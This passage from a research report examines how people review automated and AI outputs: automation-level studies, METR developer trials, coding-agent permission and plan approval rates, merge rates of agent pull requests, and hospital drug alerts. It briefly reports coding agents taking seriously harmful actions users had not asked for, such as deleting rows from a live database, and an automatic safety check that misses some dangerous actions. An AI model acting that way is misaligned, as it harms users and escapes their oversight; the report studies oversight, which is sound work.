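| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helps while everything works, but does more harm when it stops working. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The workload results varied widely around their average. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, showed no trend in four, and rose in two.

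Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose a tool that acts on approval saves two minutes per routine case compared with one that only gives a diagnosis, but adds an hour to every case in which it fails. It then saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than about 3 per cent of cases. None of these numbers can be worked out from the correlations. An experiment with two conditions scores +1 if the difference between them is significant, whether the more automated condition saved ten seconds or ten minutes.

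The meta-analysis is also poorly suited to testing whether medium levels of automation are more demanding than either extreme, because its correlations detect only trends in one direction. If workload were low in manual work, high when people had to review proposals, and low again under full automation, the rise and fall would cancel out and the correlation would be zero. Some of the experiments that found "no trend" may contain that pattern. Onnasch and colleagues do conclude that no level offers the benefits without the drawbacks, which is a reason to doubt the simple advice that medium levels are best.

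The most specific finding concerns the point where the machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments with conditions on both sides of this point, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both. The explanation is reasonable, since people probably learn more from choosing an action than from reading one, but two related experiments are weak evidence for it.

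These results are also hard to apply to review because "failure" in the meta-analysis means that the automation breaks down completely and the person has to work by hand. A reviewer more often faces a tool that is still running but has produced something wrong, and even a reviewer who is excellent at the task may not notice that she needs to do it herself.

### The objection from realistic control rooms

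Kaber opened a debate about this research in 2018 by reviewing the levels framework he had helped to develop. He accepted that the experiments gave inconsistent results, but thought that designers should keep the framework because it was handy and they had nothing better. He proposed describing the levels in more detail so that researchers could predict more precisely how people would perform at each.

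Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help if the concept was faulty. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. One of the four found that routine performance improved with more automation, one found that it got worse, and two found no effect. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect on it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested manual performance after a breakdown, and it also found no effect.

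That is a fair criticism of applying the meta-analysis to power stations, but one experiment without an effect is not strong evidence that professionals are immune. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison also leaves out a result from Sarter and Schroeder (2001), the experiment that found better routine performance. Manzey and colleagues report that when the aids in that experiment gave airline pilots inaccurate information about ice on the aircraft, the pilots did worse than with no aid. Their performance suffered more with the aid that recommended an action than with the one that only described the ice. Inaccurate information is not the kind of breakdown the meta-analysis counted, but it is much closer to a reviewer receiving a bad proposal.

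In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment, run in nuclear power station simulators. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and the expected changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

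Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other studies. In one, the automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. Experts looked for moments when the operators had lost touch with the process and judged 17 of 144 possible cases probable. The researchers examined those 17 and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. Another experiment found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failures, awareness or workload. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures, so it is weak evidence about licensed crews.

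In the remaining study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios as involving high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce these classifications from records of which automatic devices were active and for how long, but could get almost any classification depending on how they did the calculation. In a plant with many automatic devices, it may therefore be impossible to identify the "middle" well enough to measure its disadvantages. Jamieson and Skraaning also quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had started with a rigid hierarchy of levels for the cockpit and later dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot and other systems on and off in combinations that don't form a single scale.

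*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, is the fullest defence of the lumberjack effect. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis. They argue that the experiment with licensed crews tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer support kept working. A system designed to help with such faults might well improve performance during them, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the support itself fails or gives bad advice. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so routine work cannot be compared with failures.

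They also object to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators said which readings had been important. But when something goes wrong, an operator mostly needs to know whether a valve is open, not just that it matters. Operators also reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real decline in performance.

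These criticisms seem right about what the experiment can prove, but they do not supply the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that researchers define failure too narrowly. In their view, automation in real plants and aircraft often goes wrong while working as designed, because a sensor has given it false information. A reviewer then has to distrust the data as well as the recommendation.

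In a 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber recommends using levels of automation early in a project to work out which tasks a machine could take over, then turning to other methods and to data from prototypes and daily use. This later position is more modest than defending levels as a way to predict performance. The talk does not answer the objection about professionals, but a designer who followed its advice would find out from the prototype whether reviewers were struggling, and would depend much less on whether the laboratory results apply in practice.

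### People alone, AI alone and the two together

More recent trials compare a person, an AI system and the pair. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from before mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to fall short of the better of the two when making decisions, and did better when creating content. They also gained more when the person alone was better than the AI alone.

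Reviewing an AI system's answers can give a worse result than accepting them all. Suppose the system gets 90 answers in 100 right and a person gets 80. She reviews its answers and rejects 15, of which only two are wrong, then works those 15 out herself and gets 12 right. Together they score 89, which is better than the 80 she would have scored alone but worse than the 90 from accepting everything. She has also spent time reviewing 100 answers and working out 15. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages don't account for that time, so a pair that scored slightly higher than the AI might still not have been worth the effort.

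The AI systems in these experiments are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. It is still right to compare the combined score with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. As AI systems improve, a reviewer has to be better at picking out their mistakes for her rejections to raise the score.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured time instead of accuracy. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.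 So people can misjudge how a tool affects the time their work takes, even when they have just finished it. This is a different mistake from wrongly predicting whether they will accept a particular piece of code.

### Timing the review itself

Total task time does not show how much time reviewers spend deciding. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, and a reviewer does it by hand whenever she rejects a tool's output. With one tool, each review takes five minutes and she rejects 10 per cent of outputs. With another, each review takes one minute and she rejects half. Both tools average six minutes per task, but she spends five times as long on review with the first. The remedy for the first tool is to make its outputs easier to check, whereas the second tool's outputs have to be better.

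The telerobot and life-support experiments mainly measured total performance. Their workload ratings come a little closer to measuring how much work the decisions took, but students' ratings of the life-support task also covered the carbon dioxide readings and the repairs, as well as the diagnosis. The MUFASA experiment measured the decision more directly, by timing how long air traffic controllers took to accept or reject each proposal. Timing ended when they decided, so it left out the work of finding another solution.

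METR's trial has both kinds of measurement, because the researchers also classified what programmers were doing in a sample of screen recordings. When AI was allowed, programmers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4 per cent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. At the average slowdown, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, and reviewing and cleaning up account for just under 11 of those minutes. If programmers had spent no time on either and everything else had stayed the same, they would still have been slower than without AI. Deciding what to accept took only part of the 11 minutes, because that figure also includes corrections.

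This breakdown is rough because the recordings did not cover all the work. The review time also excludes any time spent writing instructions for output that the programmer then rejected.

METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), gives total times from a larger trial that began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial missed much of the benefit.

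The follow-up also had a problem that will affect any attempt to time review. Some programmers now run several AI agents at once and may review one agent's code while another is still writing. The time from the start of a task to its end then includes work on other tasks. To measure how long a decision takes, researchers would have to record when the programmer opened and left each output, and whether she came back to it before deciding.

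## Approval and rejection rates in systems in use

In an experiment, researchers usually know which outputs are faulty and can watch the reviewer work. A company that runs an automated system often has only a log of what the system proposed and which button the reviewer pressed. Logs are the obvious source of base rates because they cover far more decisions than any experiment and record people doing their own work.

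Approval logs, however, seldom show whether a programmer read the command she approved, whether it was the right command, or whether she later undid its effects. Modifications are especially likely to go unrecorded, because many systems let users only approve or reject. If she rejects a proposal, tells the tool what to change and approves its second attempt, the log contains one rejection and one approval, even though she in effect modified the output.

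### Permission requests and plans in one coding agent

According to Anthropic, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. The decision on a plan is therefore much more uncertain. Its entropy is 0.96 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, compared with 0.19 bits for a permission request.

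A careful user might well produce both figures. Sensible people can disagree about the choices in a plan. Rejecting a plan takes a minute or two, while letting a bad one go ahead could waste an hour, so she should reject plans on fairly weak suspicion. Many of the rejections are probably requests for changes, but the 39 per cent figure doesn't separate these from abandoned plans.

Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97 per cent suggests that many users are clicking out of habit, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, careful review would produce a similar rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check that now replaces many permission requests, offers some evidence on whether they are. The check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and Anthropic counts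 these blocks as false alarms. The check missed 17 per cent of a separate set of 52 real dangerous actions, but there cannot have been very many dangerous actions among the 10,000 unless it missed nearly all of them.

If one request in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of requests. Real users approve 97 per cent, so they refuse six times as many as a perfect reviewer would. The true share may be higher, because the 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's staff and may have included harmless ones that never trigger a request. If 3 per cent of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent, just as real users do, so the approval rate alone is not evidence that users approve out of habit.

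Better evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a planted dangerous command. Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. People therefore do let harmful actions through, but neither percentage shows how often this happens in ordinary work, because flagged sessions are unusual and users mostly choose which mode to work in.

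Users' settings are harder to interpret. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 62 per cent have switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. These users may be careless, or they may have decided, sometimes correctly, that checking isn't worth the time.

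When the people least interested in reviewing switch approval requests off, they drop out of the log, as do routine commands that users have allowed in advance. Anthropic's earlier article gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the log may cover a different mix of people and commands.

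The two explanations are linked, because approving harmless requests can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the same effect in hospitals, where false alarms can make overriding an alert habitual. Most of the 97 per cent are probably correct approvals of harmless commands, even if many users approve them out of habit.

### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

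A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, a project's maintainers can merge a pull request, making it part of the project, or close it without merging. Much of the research on pull requests written by coding agents uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. They were written by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Those agents are now well out of date, so their merge rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The reasons for rejection have probably changed less.

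Three studies of the same dataset of pull requests by AI coding agents produced different merge rates, depending on which projects they included and whether they counted undecided pull requests as failures. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests in those projects, or 61.3 per cent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) includes projects with 100 stars or more and reports that maintainers had merged 24,014 of 33,596 pull requests, or 71.5 per cent. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 100-star threshold but leaves out pull requests that were still open, and its figures imply a merge rate of about 77 per cent.

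The acceptance rate also depends on the agent. In Nakashima and colleagues' data, maintainers accepted 85.8 per cent of closed pull requests from Codex and 55.0 per cent of those from Copilot, compared with 82.6 per cent of those from people. Knowing which of the five agents wrote a pull request reduces the average entropy of the outcome from 0.78 to 0.71 bits, but the best guess is still "merged" for all five.

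All three teams also read samples of rejected pull requests to find out why they had failed. The table groups their categories into three.

| Sample of rejected agent pull requests | No visible reason or no human response | Duplication, inactivity, project fit and other reasons | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues (353) | 33.1% | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Ehsani and colleagues (562) | 40.6% | 35.8% | 23.7% |
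| Nakashima and colleagues (545) | 69.0% | 29.9% | 1.1% |

Ehsani and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of the reasons for rejection. Of the 562 rejected pull requests they examined, 228 had no meaningful human response, 142 duplicated other work and 24 added a feature that the maintainers didn't want. These three groups make up 70 per cent of the rejections. Another 133 had faulty code, and 99 of those failed the project's automated tests or build.

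The last column of the table varies so much partly because the teams used different evidence. Peralta and colleagues counted a failed automated check as a sign that the agent had failed, while Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the discussion. If a test fails and somebody closes the pull request without comment, the first team would attribute the closure to the code and the second would record the reason as unknown. Neither approach is clearly right, since the maintainer may have closed it for another reason without looking at the test. Peralta and colleagues also left out pull requests without human comments, which probably explains why fewer of theirs lack a visible reason.

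Faults may matter more when someone reviews the code. Agent failures account for 53 per cent of the rejections in Peralta and colleagues' study when unexplained cases are excluded. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a similar result from Hindi and colleagues, who found that non-working code was the main problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. Most rejected pull requests had no review comments.

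Reviewers often reject human work without explanation too. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 62.4 per cent of the rejected pull requests written by people, so the lack of explanation is mostly not a reaction to AI. Reviewers explicitly cited distrust of AI-generated code for only one of the 545 rejected pull requests from agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which examined only Claude Code, also found one such case, and no explanation for 64.1 per cent of the rejections. Some maintainers may distrust agents without saying so.

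Some "rejections" involved no judgement by anyone. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32.1 per cent of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Other pull requests were experiments that their authors never meant to merge. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected bug fixes to trouble on the agent's side, such as the agent becoming unreachable, and includes pull requests that contained no code. Someone judging only the quality of the code could not have predicted most of these outcomes.

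Peralta and colleagues read 364 of the merged pull requests and found that in 56 (15.4 per cent) a reviewer had asked the agent for changes or made them herself. GitHub records these as merged, but this report counts them as modified. If the same share applies to all the merged pull requests among the 9,799 from which the sample came, reviewers accepted about 53 per cent of the 9,799 as they stood, modified 10 per cent and rejected 37 per cent. The entropy of these three outcomes is 1.34 bits, compared with 0.95 for merged or not merged. The share modified varied widely between agents, from 29 of 49 merged pull requests for Copilot to one of 167 for Codex.

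A merge does not prove that anyone reviewed the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect the opposite.

### A company that doubled its output

Many pull requests on GitHub come from strangers, whereas inside a company the author and the reviewer are colleagues, who should be less likely to duplicate each other's work or build something nobody wants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within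 a year. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

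The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

The percentages understate the change. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 in the earlier period. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, which would look like an improvement to a manager who counted only written reviews. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

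A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. But when each person has twice as many reviews and writes no more comments than before, the most likely explanation is that they spend less time on each review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar trend across 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines of code fell.

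Reviewers don't seem to skip pull requests because AI wrote them. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. In the 224 organisations, about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI got a human review, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. A few prolific contributors who use AI heavily and whose work is seldom reviewed could produce this pattern. The amount of code and who submits it may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote it.

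Timestamps in these records don't measure how much effort a decision took. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for their size. On GitHub, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Both measures include waiting, so a pull request that someone reads for two minutes and merges the next morning has a review time of many hours.

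He et al. also looked for signs that quality had suffered. The merge rate fell only slightly, but they point out that it is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. A better measure is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts), and this share fell slightly.

That is somewhat reassuring, but reverts are an insensitive measure of quality. Suppose that 5 per cent of pull requests contain a serious defect, that human review catches 30 per cent of these, and that one in five of the defects that escape leads to a revert. When human review falls from 89 to 68 per cent of pull requests, the share with an escaped defect rises from about 3.7 to 4.0 per cent, and the share later reverted rises from 0.73 to 0.80 per cent. Nobody would notice such a small change in a company where so much else was changing. The result counts against a sudden collapse in quality,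 which is all that He and colleagues claim. The effect in this example is small because it assumes that human reviewers miss most defects. If they had been catching nearly all of them, cutting back on review would have done more damage.

The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its gain in output as closer to an upper bound than an average. Its problem with reviewing may also be worse than average, because a company whose output rises by a tenth has much less extra code to review.

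### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied this kind of record for much longer. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn her that the drug interacts badly with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. She can change the prescription or override the alert. Overriding an alert rejects the software's output, while accepting a coding agent's permission request approves it. A habit of clicking through therefore produces a high rejection rate for drug alerts and a high approval rate for permission requests.

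The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, combined earlier research on drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of alerts on average, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 to over 90 per cent. In a hospital with the average override rate, clinicians could therefore wrongly override anywhere from 3 to 72 of every hundred alerts.

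An older review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, covers 23 studies and more kinds of alert. Experts judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4 to 100 per cent for drug allergy alerts and 14.3 to 57 per cent for alerts about older patients. Experts assessing the same overrides usually agreed, so much of the variation probably comes from the alerts and the criteria each team used.

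A high override rate can be due mostly to the software. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers had overridden 88.2 per cent. Pharmacists made recommendations in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2 per cent of those recommendations, or about 25 per thousand overrides reviewed, so overriding an alert was usually the right decision. Nearly half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood-thinning drugs, and the software raised false alarms partly because it ignored details about the patient.

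Elsewhere, more of the overrides were mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians accepted 40 per cent of the remaining alerts, and experts judged 68.2 per cent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the second figure may not hold for their colleagues. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of serious harm, such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

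A response recorded as an override can also be a modification. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. In 27.1 per cent of these overrides, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended, and in another 33 per cent, that they would monitor the patient as recommended. If these reasons are accurate, more than half of the overrides followed the advice at least in part. But doctors may pick whichever reason lets them continue, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reasons like "will monitor" give little information about why someone overrode an alert.

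As with the coding agent, how predictable the outcome is depends heavily on the kind of output. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9 per cent of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2 per cent of those that triggered a warning and 1.0 per cent of those that triggered a reminder, giving entropies of 0.20, 0.99 and 0.08 bits respectively. Someone who didn't know the alert level could guess the outcome correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for someone who did. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the warnings. Doctors probably had little freedom to ignore a mandatory alert, so the predictability of those outcomes may reflect the software more than the doctors' judgement.

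Responses to a single type of alert can vary widely. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent from 2020 to 2024, but emergency clinicians accepted 96 per cent of the alerts and rheumatologists 43 per cent. Prescribers accepted only 40 per cent when the patient had taken such painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 96 per cent when the patient had not. Presumably, prescribers see good reason to ignore the warning if the patient has already taken the drug without trouble.

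### Judging oversight from a rate

A refusal rate combines three quantities:

*refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f*

Here *d* is the share of outputs that deserve refusal, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *f* is the share of sound outputs that she refuses. A log records only the overall refusal rate, so when dangerous commands are rare, a rate of 3 per cent could come from a reviewer who catches all of them or from one who catches none.

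The overall refusal rate does, however, limit how many bad outputs reviewers can have caught. If an independent audit found that 10 per cent of a tool's outputs deserved refusal and reviewers refused only 3 per cent, they caught at most 30 per cent of the bad ones, even if every refusal was correct. A rate can therefore sometimes prove that oversight is poor, but not that it is good. The same reasoning applies to alerts, where the audit would count false alarms instead of outputs that deserved refusal.

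To learn how often reviewers decide correctly, somebody has to examine a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs. Hospitals often check only the alerts that doctors overrode, so they can't tell how often a doctor accepts a false alarm and withholds a useful drug. Similarly, someone who checks only merged code can't tell how much good work reviewers rejected.

Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a good decision. In the review of medication alerts, experts could often rely on published guidelines, and their agreement was between 0.79 and 0.97 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, asked two people to judge whether each of 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence that somebody had tested the change, and their agreement was only 0.154. A company auditing its code reviews this way would first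 have to write down what counts as a properly checked pull request. Planting known faults avoids much of this difficulty, because whoever plants a fault already knows the right answer.

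## Studies that forecast the reviewer's decision

Researchers can also use logs of past decisions to test directly whether outcomes are predictable. They train a statistical model on some of the decisions, then count how often it correctly predicts the others using only information available before each one was made. Several teams have done this with AI-written code. Their models range from barely better than guessing to fairly accurate, and the most accurate one uses no information about the particular output.

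### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest forecast is always to predict the most common outcome, so a model needs to do better than that. This is easy to overlook because many papers report a score called F1, which is high for the simple forecast whenever acceptance is common. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted acceptances that turn out to be right) with recall (the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted):

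*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

F1 doesn't count correct predictions of rejection, so a forecast can score highly without identifying any. If reviewers accept a share p of outputs and the forecast is always "accept", precision is p, recall is 1 and F1 is 2p/(1 + p). F1 is then 0.76 at the 61 per cent merge rate that Peralta and colleagues found for agents' pull requests, and 0.95 at a rate of 90 per cent.

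Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, has much the same problem. AUC avoids it. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen accepted output a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. A model that makes the same prediction every time scores 0.5, whatever the base rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Pull requests at the moment of submission

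Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict whether maintainers would merge pull requests by people and by agents in the AIDev dataset. Their models used only what a maintainer could see when the pull request arrived, such as the length of its title and description, the number of lines and files it changed, the project's popularity and the time of day. The models did not use comments, test results or later changes to the code.

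Some of the inputs used to predict a reviewer's decision can change after a pull request is submitted. A forecast that relies on them comes too late to be useful, but leaving them out makes the decision much harder to predict. Pansuriya and colleagues cite earlier work by Dey and Mockus, whose model had an AUC of 0.94 with all its inputs and 0.77 without these.

Pansuriya and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.958. Always predicting "merged" scored 0.957, because maintainers had merged 91.8 per cent of the pull requests. At that rate, maintainers would reject 82 of every 1,000 pull requests. The model's precision and recall imply that it would flag about five of the 1,000 as likely rejections, three of them correctly, and miss the other 79 rejections.

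The model's AUC was 0.676, which means that, given one pull request that maintainers merged and one that they rejected, it would correctly identify the merged one about two times in three. It may do worse on a new project, because the training and test data could include pull requests from the same project.

Pansuriya and colleagues conclude that predicting acceptance is feasible and recommend using the models for advice rather than automatic decisions. That conclusion seems too strong for the yes-or-no prediction, which is practically the same as always predicting "merged". The ranking might help a maintainer decide what to review first.

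They also tested pull requests from agents alone, but report only that merged and rejected ones were slightly easier to tell apart than among people's pull requests. In a sample with equal numbers from agents and people, the AUC of their best model fell to 0.609. A simpler model had an accuracy of 0.873 and an F1 of 0.932 on this sample. Always predicting "merged" would give the same scores if maintainers had merged 87.3 per cent of the pull requests. Together, these scores mean that the model identified almost none of the rejections.

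It is unsurprising that the models missed so many rejections. As the previous section described, maintainers close many pull requests from agents because they duplicate other work, add something unwanted or become inactive, and the length of a description is a poor indicator of any of these problems. Pansuriya and colleagues also found small, clearly described changes that reviewers rejected for missing tests or faulty logic, and sprawling changes that they merged quickly because such work was routine in that project.

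### Code suggestions at one company

Forecasts can be much better when the model has data on the reviewer's habits. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions that a tool at a large technology company made to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. The tool shows a few lines of grey text as a developer types, which she accepts by pressing a key or rejects by continuing to type.

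The model makes its prediction before the suggestion appears, and none of its twelve inputs describes the suggestion. Seven describe the developer's recent habits, such as the share of suggestions she has accepted, four describe the project, and one is the version of her code editor.

The model's accuracy was 0.973. The paper's other figures imply that developers accepted about 9.5 per cent of suggestions, so always predicting "reject" would have an accuracy of about 0.905. Out of 1,000 suggestions, that would produce 95 mistakes, compared with the model's 27. The model would correctly predict 82 of the 95 acceptances and wrongly predict that 14 rejected suggestions would be accepted. Knowing its prediction reduces the average entropy of the decision from about 0.45 to 0.15 bits. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where always giving the same answer would have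 an accuracy of 0.5, the model's accuracy was 0.922.

This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that nobody can predict the outcome of a review. The improvement over the two methods Jiang and colleagues chose for comparison is less impressive, because both did worse than always predicting "reject". A language model with the same inputs had an accuracy of 0.864, and the company's existing filter had one of 0.574.

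The editor's version was the most important input. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.899, slightly below the accuracy of always predicting "reject". The model still found 74 per cent of the acceptances, but more than half of its predicted acceptances were wrong. Removing the developer's past acceptance ratio had the next largest effect, reducing accuracy to about 0.908.

Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor. Jiang and colleagues explain that the version shows which AI model the tool used, and that these models had not kept up with changes in the code libraries developers used. But the version could also reflect a particular team, a stage of a project or a change in how the software recorded acceptances. In any of these cases, the forecasting model would probably need retraining whenever the company released a new version.

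It is also doubtful that the result would hold for new developers. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the last 20 per cent. That is a sensible test of how well it would predict the same group's decisions a few weeks later, but they did not hold back any developers for the test. A newcomer has no acceptance history, and when they removed all the inputs about developers, accuracy was 0.903, about the same as always predicting "reject". They had also selected the twelve inputs using all the data, including the test period, which may have slightly inflated the result.

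Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested predictions for new people. They used 1,096 suggestions that GitHub Copilot had made to 21 programmers, and predicted each programmer's decisions with a model trained on the other 20. The model was right 61.9 per cent of the time. The programmers had also labelled what they were doing at each moment with one of twelve states, and a model that included these labels was right 83.6 per cent of the time.

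The programmers labelled their states afterwards, when they knew which suggestions they had accepted, and this may have influenced the labels. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that a programmer may accept a suggestion when she is stuck and ignore the same one when she is in the middle of another thought. This could be one reason reviewers sometimes disagree with their own earlier decisions. It also gives the reviewer an advantage over anyone predicting from the log, because she knows her own state at the time.

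### A filter that watches the editor

In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) built a filter that uses a programmer's behaviour in the code editor to predict whether they will accept a suggestion. Its inputs include typing speed, pauses, undo commands and the share of recent suggestions the programmer accepted, but not the code itself. If acceptance looks unlikely, the tool doesn't request a suggestion from the language model.

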